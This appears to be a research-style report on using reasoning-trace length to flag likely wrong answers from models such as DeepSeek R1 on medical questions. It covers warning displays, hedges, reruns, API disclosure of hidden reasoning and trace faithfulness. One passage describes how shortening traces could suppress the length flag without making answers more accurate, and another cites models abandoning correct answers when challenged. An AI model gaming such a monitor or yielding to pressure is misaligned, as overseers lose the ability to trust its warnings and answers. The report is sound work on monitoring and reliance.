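| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This only partly supports their conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but it is still disappointing for a builder who wants users to miss fewer errors. When participants said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgments were correct.

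Showing arguments for and against the answer gave the best result when the answer was wrong. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so a gap of 7 points could be chance. Showing these arguments only with flagged answers is worth testing, because the extra text would then appear only when there is some reason for doubt.

The wording of a displayed trace can also affect trust. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot gave advice on personal problems, in some versions after showing a few lines of "thinking" for five seconds. People described it as trustworthy and competent when those lines stressed expertise, even though the same prompt produced the advice in every version.

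### Hedges and percentages

The best evidence on warnings in words comes from *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. In two groups, half of the AI's answers included a hedge. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with the AI less often and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

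Kim and colleagues placed the hedges without regard to whether the answer was right, so the gain came from making people more cautious towards a system that deserved very little trust. R1 was right 93% of the time on its 100 questions, and about 77% of the time on the answers that the 5,000-character flag would mark. With a system that accurate, the same caution could lead people to abandon more right answers than wrong ones.

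The strength of the hedge matters as well. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Few writers would expect a 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", and it may be partly chance, but the larger differences are clear. If users responded as these people did, "I'm not sure" would be far too strong a warning for answers that are right three times in four. A first-person hedge would also be inaccurate for a length flag, because the warning comes from a program that counts characters, not from the model.

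Percentages are less vague, but they also have limits. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores helped people trust an AI system to the right degree but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar result when confidence was expressed in words. When they kept only the judgments in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence tracked the model's accuracy better, but their own answers were no more accurate. A good warning can help people decide when to check an answer, but they also need a way to check it.

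### Four ways to display the flag

Suppose R1 answers a medical question after a 6,000-character trace, or about 1,500 tokens. The 100-answer example could support any of these messages:

| Display | Sample message | What a user could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw token count | "Reasoning: 1,500 tokens" | The model was thorough, so the answer is good. |
| Binary warning | "This answer may be unreliable." | The answer is probably wrong, and answers without a warning are safe. |
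| Probability band | "Chance that this answer is wrong: 10% to 20%" | The figure takes account of this patient and this question. |
| Reason and observed error rate | "The model's reasoning was unusually long. In a test on 100 exam questions, about 5 of 24 answers with reasoning this long were wrong. Check before acting." | Long reasoning causes errors, or the rate on real cases will be the same. |

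The token count is the worst choice, because users who don't know the usual length can't interpret it and will most likely guess wrong. The binary warning at least correctly signals that an answer is less reliable, but it looks the same whether flagged answers are wrong 7% or 63% of the time, the range across the base rates in the earlier examples.

The probability band gives the most specific figure, but its main problem is that such a specific figure needs a lot of data to support it. Under the lognormal curves, the 10% to 20% band covers traces of about 5,400 to 7,000 characters. About ten of the 100 answers would fall in that range, and only one or two of them would be wrong. A builder needs hundreds of labelled answers before showing a band this narrow.

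The fourth message seems best for a product with modest evidence. It shows users that most flagged answers are right and that the rate comes from an exam. It uses the rate for all flagged answers, which takes less data to estimate than the rate for a narrow band. The figure of 5 in 24 comes from the approximation, and a real message should use exact counts. The message is longer than the others, so some people won't read it. A short first line, with the test result one click away, might be a reasonable compromise.

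None of the experiments above compared these displays for a length flag. Microsoft warns in its design guidance that attempts to reduce excessive trust in AI can backfire, and recommends testing them with a system's actual users. The test should include both right and wrong answers, with and without flags, because a message that makes people reject more wrong answers may also make them reject more right ones.

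### Green marks on short answers

A designer might go further and put a green tick on answers with traces under 5,000 characters. This would be a stronger claim than showing no warning, because a tick is an explicit statement that something has checked the answer and found it sound, and the program has only counted characters. People may still draw some reassurance from the absence of a warning, as they did with unlabelled headlines.

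To justify a warning, a builder has to show that flagged answers are wrong often enough to be worth checking, whereas a tick requires evidence that errors are rare among the ticked answers. The 100-answer example doesn't provide that evidence, because the error rate among its unflagged answers could be as high as 9%.

A tick would also appear on answers with the errors that length is least likely to reveal, such as a wrongly recalled date or a misread question. If a designer wants to show that the flag is working, a neutral note such as "Reasoning length: usual range" would be safer.

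### Asking the user to check

The simplest response to a flag is to ask the user to check the answer, but this works only if the user can do better than the model. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people without specialist knowledge gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time. A warning that only encourages such people to reconsider could easily make results worse.

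The warning should therefore come with a source that readers can check the answer against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. For a drug dose, a link to the relevant page of a prescribing guide would probably help more than further explanation from the model.

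False alarms also make people less willing to check. Hospitals have long had this problem with prescribing software, which warns about allergies, interactions and doses. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. If users dismissed length flags at those rates without checking, the flags would lead them to check only 3% to 39% of errors, down from 77%.

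Users are sometimes right to override a warning. Nanji and colleagues judged about half of overrides appropriate in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), a study of outpatient prescribing in which clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts. More than three-quarters of R1's flagged answers are right, so a perfect checker would dismiss those flags. The builder should therefore measure how often users dismiss flags on wrong answers, not just how often they dismiss flags overall.

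Drug alerts usually name a specific danger, such as an interaction between two medicines. A length flag doesn't show where the error might be, so people may find it even easier to ignore. This is a good reason to interrupt users only on serious topics and use a less intrusive notice elsewhere.

### Running the model again

A second run saves the user's time, but Moëll and colleagues propose a prompt for it that says the reasoning is likely incorrect, which would be false for most of R1's flagged answers. They tried ChatGPT-4o only on the seven questions that R1 had failed. That trial can't settle whether reruns help, because it could show wrong answers being corrected but not correct answers being changed to wrong ones.

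Older models often changed their answers under this kind of pressure. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban and colleagues challenged ten language models on their answers to classification questions. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. Current reasoning models may change their answers less often, but a builder has to measure this. If even 15% of R1's flagged right answers became wrong, that would cancel the benefit of correcting half of the flagged wrong ones.

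A fair test would take flagged answers already known to be right or wrong and rerun each one three ways: with the original prompt, with a neutral request to check the answer, and with a statement that the reasoning is likely incorrect. Repeating the original prompt matters because a model's answers vary between attempts, so some errors would disappear without any special prompt. For each version, the builder would count how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong.

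This takes a lot of data. If a prompt corrected 20 wrong answers and spoiled 10 right ones, the difference could still be due to chance (p is about 0.10). If the prompt corrects half of the flagged errors, 20 corrections require 40 flagged errors, and R1 would have to answer about 740 exam questions to produce that many.

It is probably better to leave the first trace out of the second run. In *Can You Trust What I Think?* (Xu, 2026), models checked individual facts from biographies they had written. They could do this when shown only the fact, but were more easily misled when also shown the full trace. The results are preliminary and mostly from small models, but they fit the earlier finding that abandoned branches in a trace harm the reasoning that follows.

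The second answer can be used to check the first without replacing it. Suppose a fresh run disagrees with 60% of the wrong flagged answers and 10% of the right ones. Out of 100 flagged answers, about 22 would have two conflicting answers, and the first answer would be wrong in 64% of those cases. Those 22 are a much better list to give an expert than all 100. But about 12% of the other 78 would be wrong too, so agreement between the runs isn't a good enough reason to remove the warning.

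### Expert review and withholding answers

Expert review suits serious questions, but it can become expensive. A service that gives 1,000 answers a day at R1's rates would produce about 237 flags. Reviewing them at 5 minutes each would take nearly 20 hours of expert time a day. At the rates assumed above, reviewing only the cases where two runs disagreed would take a little over 4 hours, but the experts would see only 60% of the flagged errors.

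When nobody can check an answer in time, the product can withhold it. For every 100 questions, withholding R1's flagged answers would keep about 5 wrong answers and 18 right ones from users. Withholding is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A student revising for an exam would lose too many right answers. A patient asking whether to double a dose is probably better off with a pharmacist's phone number than with an answer that has nearly a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

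## Deciding what to disclose when the reasoning is hidden

Someone deciding whether to trust an answer, flagged or not, may want to know how long the reasoning was and what it contained. With most commercial models in late 2026, neither the user nor the business that built the product can read the reasoning. The business can usually get an exact count of the reasoning tokens, and has to decide what to tell users.

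### What developers can see

OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, says that developers cannot get the raw reasoning. They can request a summary of it, and each response includes the exact number of reasoning tokens.

Anthropic's rules are similar. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, also leave out the summary unless the developer asks for it. Developers can't rely on asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer, because several Claude models may refuse.

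Google's guide, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8, also offers a summary on request and a count of the full reasoning tokens.

Developers who run an open-weight model on their own computers can see its entire reasoning trace. One user in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, points out that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss gives full access to its reasoning.

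| Model | Full trace | Summary | Reasoning-token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's commercial models | no | on request | yes |
| Claude | no | on request for newer models | yes |
| Gemini | no | on request | yes |
| gpt-oss, run by the developer | yes | not needed | the developer can count |

Developers can also measure how long any of these models takes to respond. Ordinary users see only what the product displays, which may be a summary of the reasoning, the thinking time or nothing.

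Some interfaces to a model don't report how many reasoning tokens it used. In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a developer reported that one interface to Gemini 2.5 Flash omitted this count. The response listed 15 tokens for the question, 18 for the answer and 175 in total, so the other 142 were presumably reasoning. A builder should check that the interface reports the count before promising users a warning flag.

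The count can also leave out reasoning that an answer depends on. OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards can reuse their reasoning from earlier in a conversation. If a long trace contains a mistake, the answer to a follow-up question may depend on that mistake and still have a low count.

### Why summaries and seconds are poor substitutes

A summary's length depends on the program that produced it. In OpenAI's example, the answer to "What is the capital of France?" is six words long, but the summary of the reasoning is about 75 words. Anthropic's example summary is a few short lines of arithmetic for a question about the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462.

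Anthropic uses a different model to write the summaries. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, states that the summarizer's instructions are "subject to change". A change could shorten every summary while the traces stayed the same.

Even with a stable summarizer, summary length could lose much of the signal in trace length. Suppose a summary's length grows with the square root of the trace's length, so a trace four times as long gets a summary twice as long. Suppose also that individual summaries vary around that length by a factor of two either way (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Under the lognormal curves for R1, the AUROC would fall from 0.87 using trace length to about 0.65 using summary length.

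The o3 model sometimes omits the reasoning summary, particularly when the request includes tools, according to a reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, another thread on OpenAI's forum. A program that treated a missing summary as a short trace would pass those answers without a warning.

Claude models can also write progress updates between tool calls, such as saying that they have found a bug and are about to fix it. When a developer requests summaries, these updates arrive in the same form as summarized reasoning, so a program that counts characters would include both. Anthropic advises developers not to rely on the length of an update's text.

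Elapsed time is also a poor guide to the length of a hidden trace. If a model writes 100 tokens a second when its servers are quiet and 50 when they are busy, a 3,000-token trace takes 30 or 60 seconds. A 1,000-token trace takes 10 seconds on a quiet server, but 35 if the model also waits 25 seconds for a web search, so it could easily look like the longer trace.

Developers can also shorten the wait through display choices, though these don't make the answer any more reliable. Anthropic says answers start to appear sooner when a developer leaves out the summary, although the model does the same amount of reasoning. OpenAI suggests asking the model for a short preamble before it reasons further, so that users see the first words earlier.

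### What a count reveals

Anthropic says that returning summaries instead of full reasoning traces prevents misuse, and OpenAI describes some of its limits on reusing hidden reasoning as safeguards against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A token count gives a competitor almost nothing to train on, so a company loses little by disclosing it.

Users cannot check the reasoning token count. It comes from the company that charges for those tokens, and it won't match the number of tokens in the summary. An outside auditor could check it if the company supplied a sample of raw traces in confidence. Even an accurate count is little use to someone who doesn't know how often the model is wrong at that length.

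Publishing the threshold lets a hospital give the model its own questions, record the counts and measure how many errors the flag misses. The hospital cannot do this properly if the threshold is secret and the provider could change it at any time.

### When the threshold becomes a target

Publishing a threshold could lead developers to train a model to write less, which would remove warnings without making the model more accurate. Developers could also do this by accident while trying to cut costs.

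Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, trained models to stop once they had found the right answer. After some preparatory training, they used reinforcement learning with a penalty for text written after the first correct answer in the output. If $L$ is the total number of tokens and $L_{\text{first}}$ the number up to that point, the penalty is

$$\frac{L-L_{\text{first}}}{L}$$

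when the final answer is right, and zero when it is wrong. A model that first reaches the right answer after 600 tokens and then writes another 400 loses 0.4 from its reward.

The table shows average results on seven tests of mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, for the version of the method that shortened Qwen3-8B's output most.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
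|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.9% | 48.3% | 7,619 | 5,918 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 68.7% | 8,298 | 5,918 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 72.2% | 7,294 | 4,372 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 50.3% | 50.7% | 6,272 | 4,612 |

These are good results for anyone who pays by the token. But Qwen3-32B now makes about 10% more errors with 40% less text, so a flag that keeps the old length threshold would probably appear less often, even though the model is slightly less accurate.

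The damage to the flag depends on which traces get shorter, and the averages combine right and wrong answers. The R1 curves show how much this matters. Suppose that training shortens some or all of R1's traces by 40% without changing any answers, and the threshold stays at 5,000 characters:

| Traces shortened by 40% | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Unflagged error rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
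| None | 77% | 20% | 2.1% | 0.87 |
| Right answers only | 77% | 4% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| All answers | 38% | 4% | 4.6% | 0.87 |
| Wrong answers only | 38% | 20% | 5.5% | 0.67 |

Shortening only the traces for right answers would greatly improve the flag. The penalty used by Rakotonirina and colleagues applies only to right answers, so it pushes in that direction, but a model that learns to stop earlier may also do so on questions it gets wrong. For comparison, they also tested a method that cuts off long traces during training. That method seems more likely to weaken the flag, because the longest traces disproportionately lead to wrong answers.

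Researchers already use scores that reward shorter output. One score in the same study counts a right answer only if it came in under a token limit, and averages the results over a range of limits. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 71.6 to 76.6 after training, although its accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points. A developer competing on that score would have a good reason to shorten traces even if the model made somewhat more errors.

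A business can shorten traces without any training. According to Anthropic, instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation, can make Claude reason less often. The practical defence is to publish the catch rate and the unflagged error rate along with the threshold, and to measure both rates on questions the developer doesn't choose. Shorter traces would then lower the published catch rate instead of making the model look more reliable.

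Text supplied by other people, such as a web page or an attached document, can also lengthen a trace and trigger a flag.

### Whether the trace is a faithful record

A company could make its counts verifiable by publishing the whole trace, but the trace may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. It may also express more or less doubt than the model's internal activity suggests. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, June 2026) measured this mismatch in seven models, on questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects.

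The researchers split each trace into steps and had another language model rate how decisively each step was worded, from 0 to 1. They estimated the internal confidence of the model that wrote the trace in three ways, using its internal activity, its token probabilities, and how consistently it repeated a step when restarted just before it. A step's faithfulness is one minus the gap between its decisiveness and the model's confidence. For example, a step with a decisiveness of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.7.

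They also plotted faithfulness against trace length for two of the models, QwQ-32B and a version of Qwen3-8B trained on R1's traces. Long traces were not consistently more or less faithful than short ones on any of the five datasets, and the choice of confidence estimate made more difference than length did.

This part of the study relies on looking at plots, and the smaller model's traces often hit the token limit, which could hide a pattern among the longest ones. The three estimates also disagree. Across whole traces, decisive wording had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence from token probabilities, but only 0.10 with confidence from repeated steps. This makes it hard to say how faithful any particular trace is.

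Reasoning training can make a model sound more doubtful without lowering its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version trained on R1's reasoning traces. On SuperGPQA, the median output grew from about 800 tokens to 7,300, and the average decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Confidence estimated from token probabilities rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. Some of the "wait" and "maybe" in a reasoning trace may therefore be a style copied from another model.

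None of this rules out a length flag. The flag depends on wrong answers having longer traces, which can be true even if the traces poorly describe how the model reached those answers. Faithfulness matters much more when a person reads the trace to judge an answer.

One of their examples shows that a short, confident trace can be misleading. In a story, someone moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit dashboard, and the question is where a man who didn't see the move would look for it. QwQ-32B wrongly answered "the dashboard" after three steps, and its confidence from repeated steps was 1.0, the maximum. The smaller model took 147 steps to reach the right answer, the cabin, with a confidence of only 0.535. Neither a length flag nor a consistency test would have caught QwQ-32B's error, though the researchers chose this case to illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how common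 such errors are.

### The case for showing the trace as well

An imperfect reasoning trace can still expose a mistake. Moëll and colleagues consider R1's visible trace an advantage over OpenAI's o1 and o3, which hide theirs, because in the infant's case R1 reached the right option in its trace but gave a different final answer.

This happened once in 100 questions, so it only modestly supports showing every trace to every user. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, traces did not help people reject wrong answers, which is another reason for caution. But those participants mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves, whereas a clinician has a better chance of noticing that the reasoning and the answer disagree.

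A provider that hides the trace could still have a program compare the trace's conclusion with the final answer before sending it, and hold back any answer that disagrees. Only the provider can do this reliably, because the summary may leave out the conclusion. For expert users, it is probably best to show the answer and any warning first, with the trace or its summary one click away.

### What to publish with the flag

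Users need to know how well the flag performed and what it was tested on, whether or not they can see the trace. The table lists what a provider should publish, using the first medical study as an example. The rates are again approximate.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | DeepSeek R1, through DeepSeek's own service, default settings |
| Date of the test | the day the model answered, since a provider can put a newer model behind the same name |
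| Test population | 100 multiple-choice questions drawn at random from MedQA |
| Overall errors | 7 of 100 |
| Threshold | 5,000 characters of reasoning |
| Share of answers flagged | about 24% |
| Catch rate | about 5 of 7 errors (95% interval 29% to 96%) |
| Unflagged error rate | about 2 of 77 answers (95% interval 0.3% to 9%) |

Readers need both the catch rate and the unflagged error rate. If a model is rarely wrong, even a flag that never appears has a low unflagged error rate, but its catch rate is zero. Readers also need the share of answers flagged, because a flag that appears on nearly every answer has a high catch rate.

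Readers can also check whether the published figures are consistent. If $p$ is the overall error rate, $C$ the catch rate and $q$ the share of answers flagged, then

$$\text{unflagged error rate}=\frac{p(1-C)}{1-q}.$$

For the approximated R1 rates, this gives 0.07 × 0.23 / 0.76, or about 2.1%. A provider whose figures don't fit this formula has made a mistake or taken the figures from different tests.

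The provider should describe the test questions in enough detail for buyers to see how their own questions differ. In the example, "medical questions" would be too vague, because a clinician's questions, unlike the test questions, don't come with answer options. The provider should also publish separate rates for high-risk topics such as drug doses, and replace all the figures when the model changes.

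### Accuracy information under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of this information for high-risk systems. The instructions that providers give to organisations using a system must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

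The Act doesn't specifically require providers to disclose a warning's catch rate or unflagged error rate. A provider of a system like R1 could report 93% accuracy on medical exam questions without telling buyers how many errors the flag misses. The Act does require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. If a provider presents a length flag as part of that oversight, there is a good argument that its instructions should explain how often the flag fails.

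These duties are also limited to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, and to AI in some regulated products, which can include medical devices. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone asks it about a medicine.

The duties have not yet taken effect, either. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a European hospital that wants to know the unflagged error rate will probably have to ask for it in the contract or measure it with its own questions.
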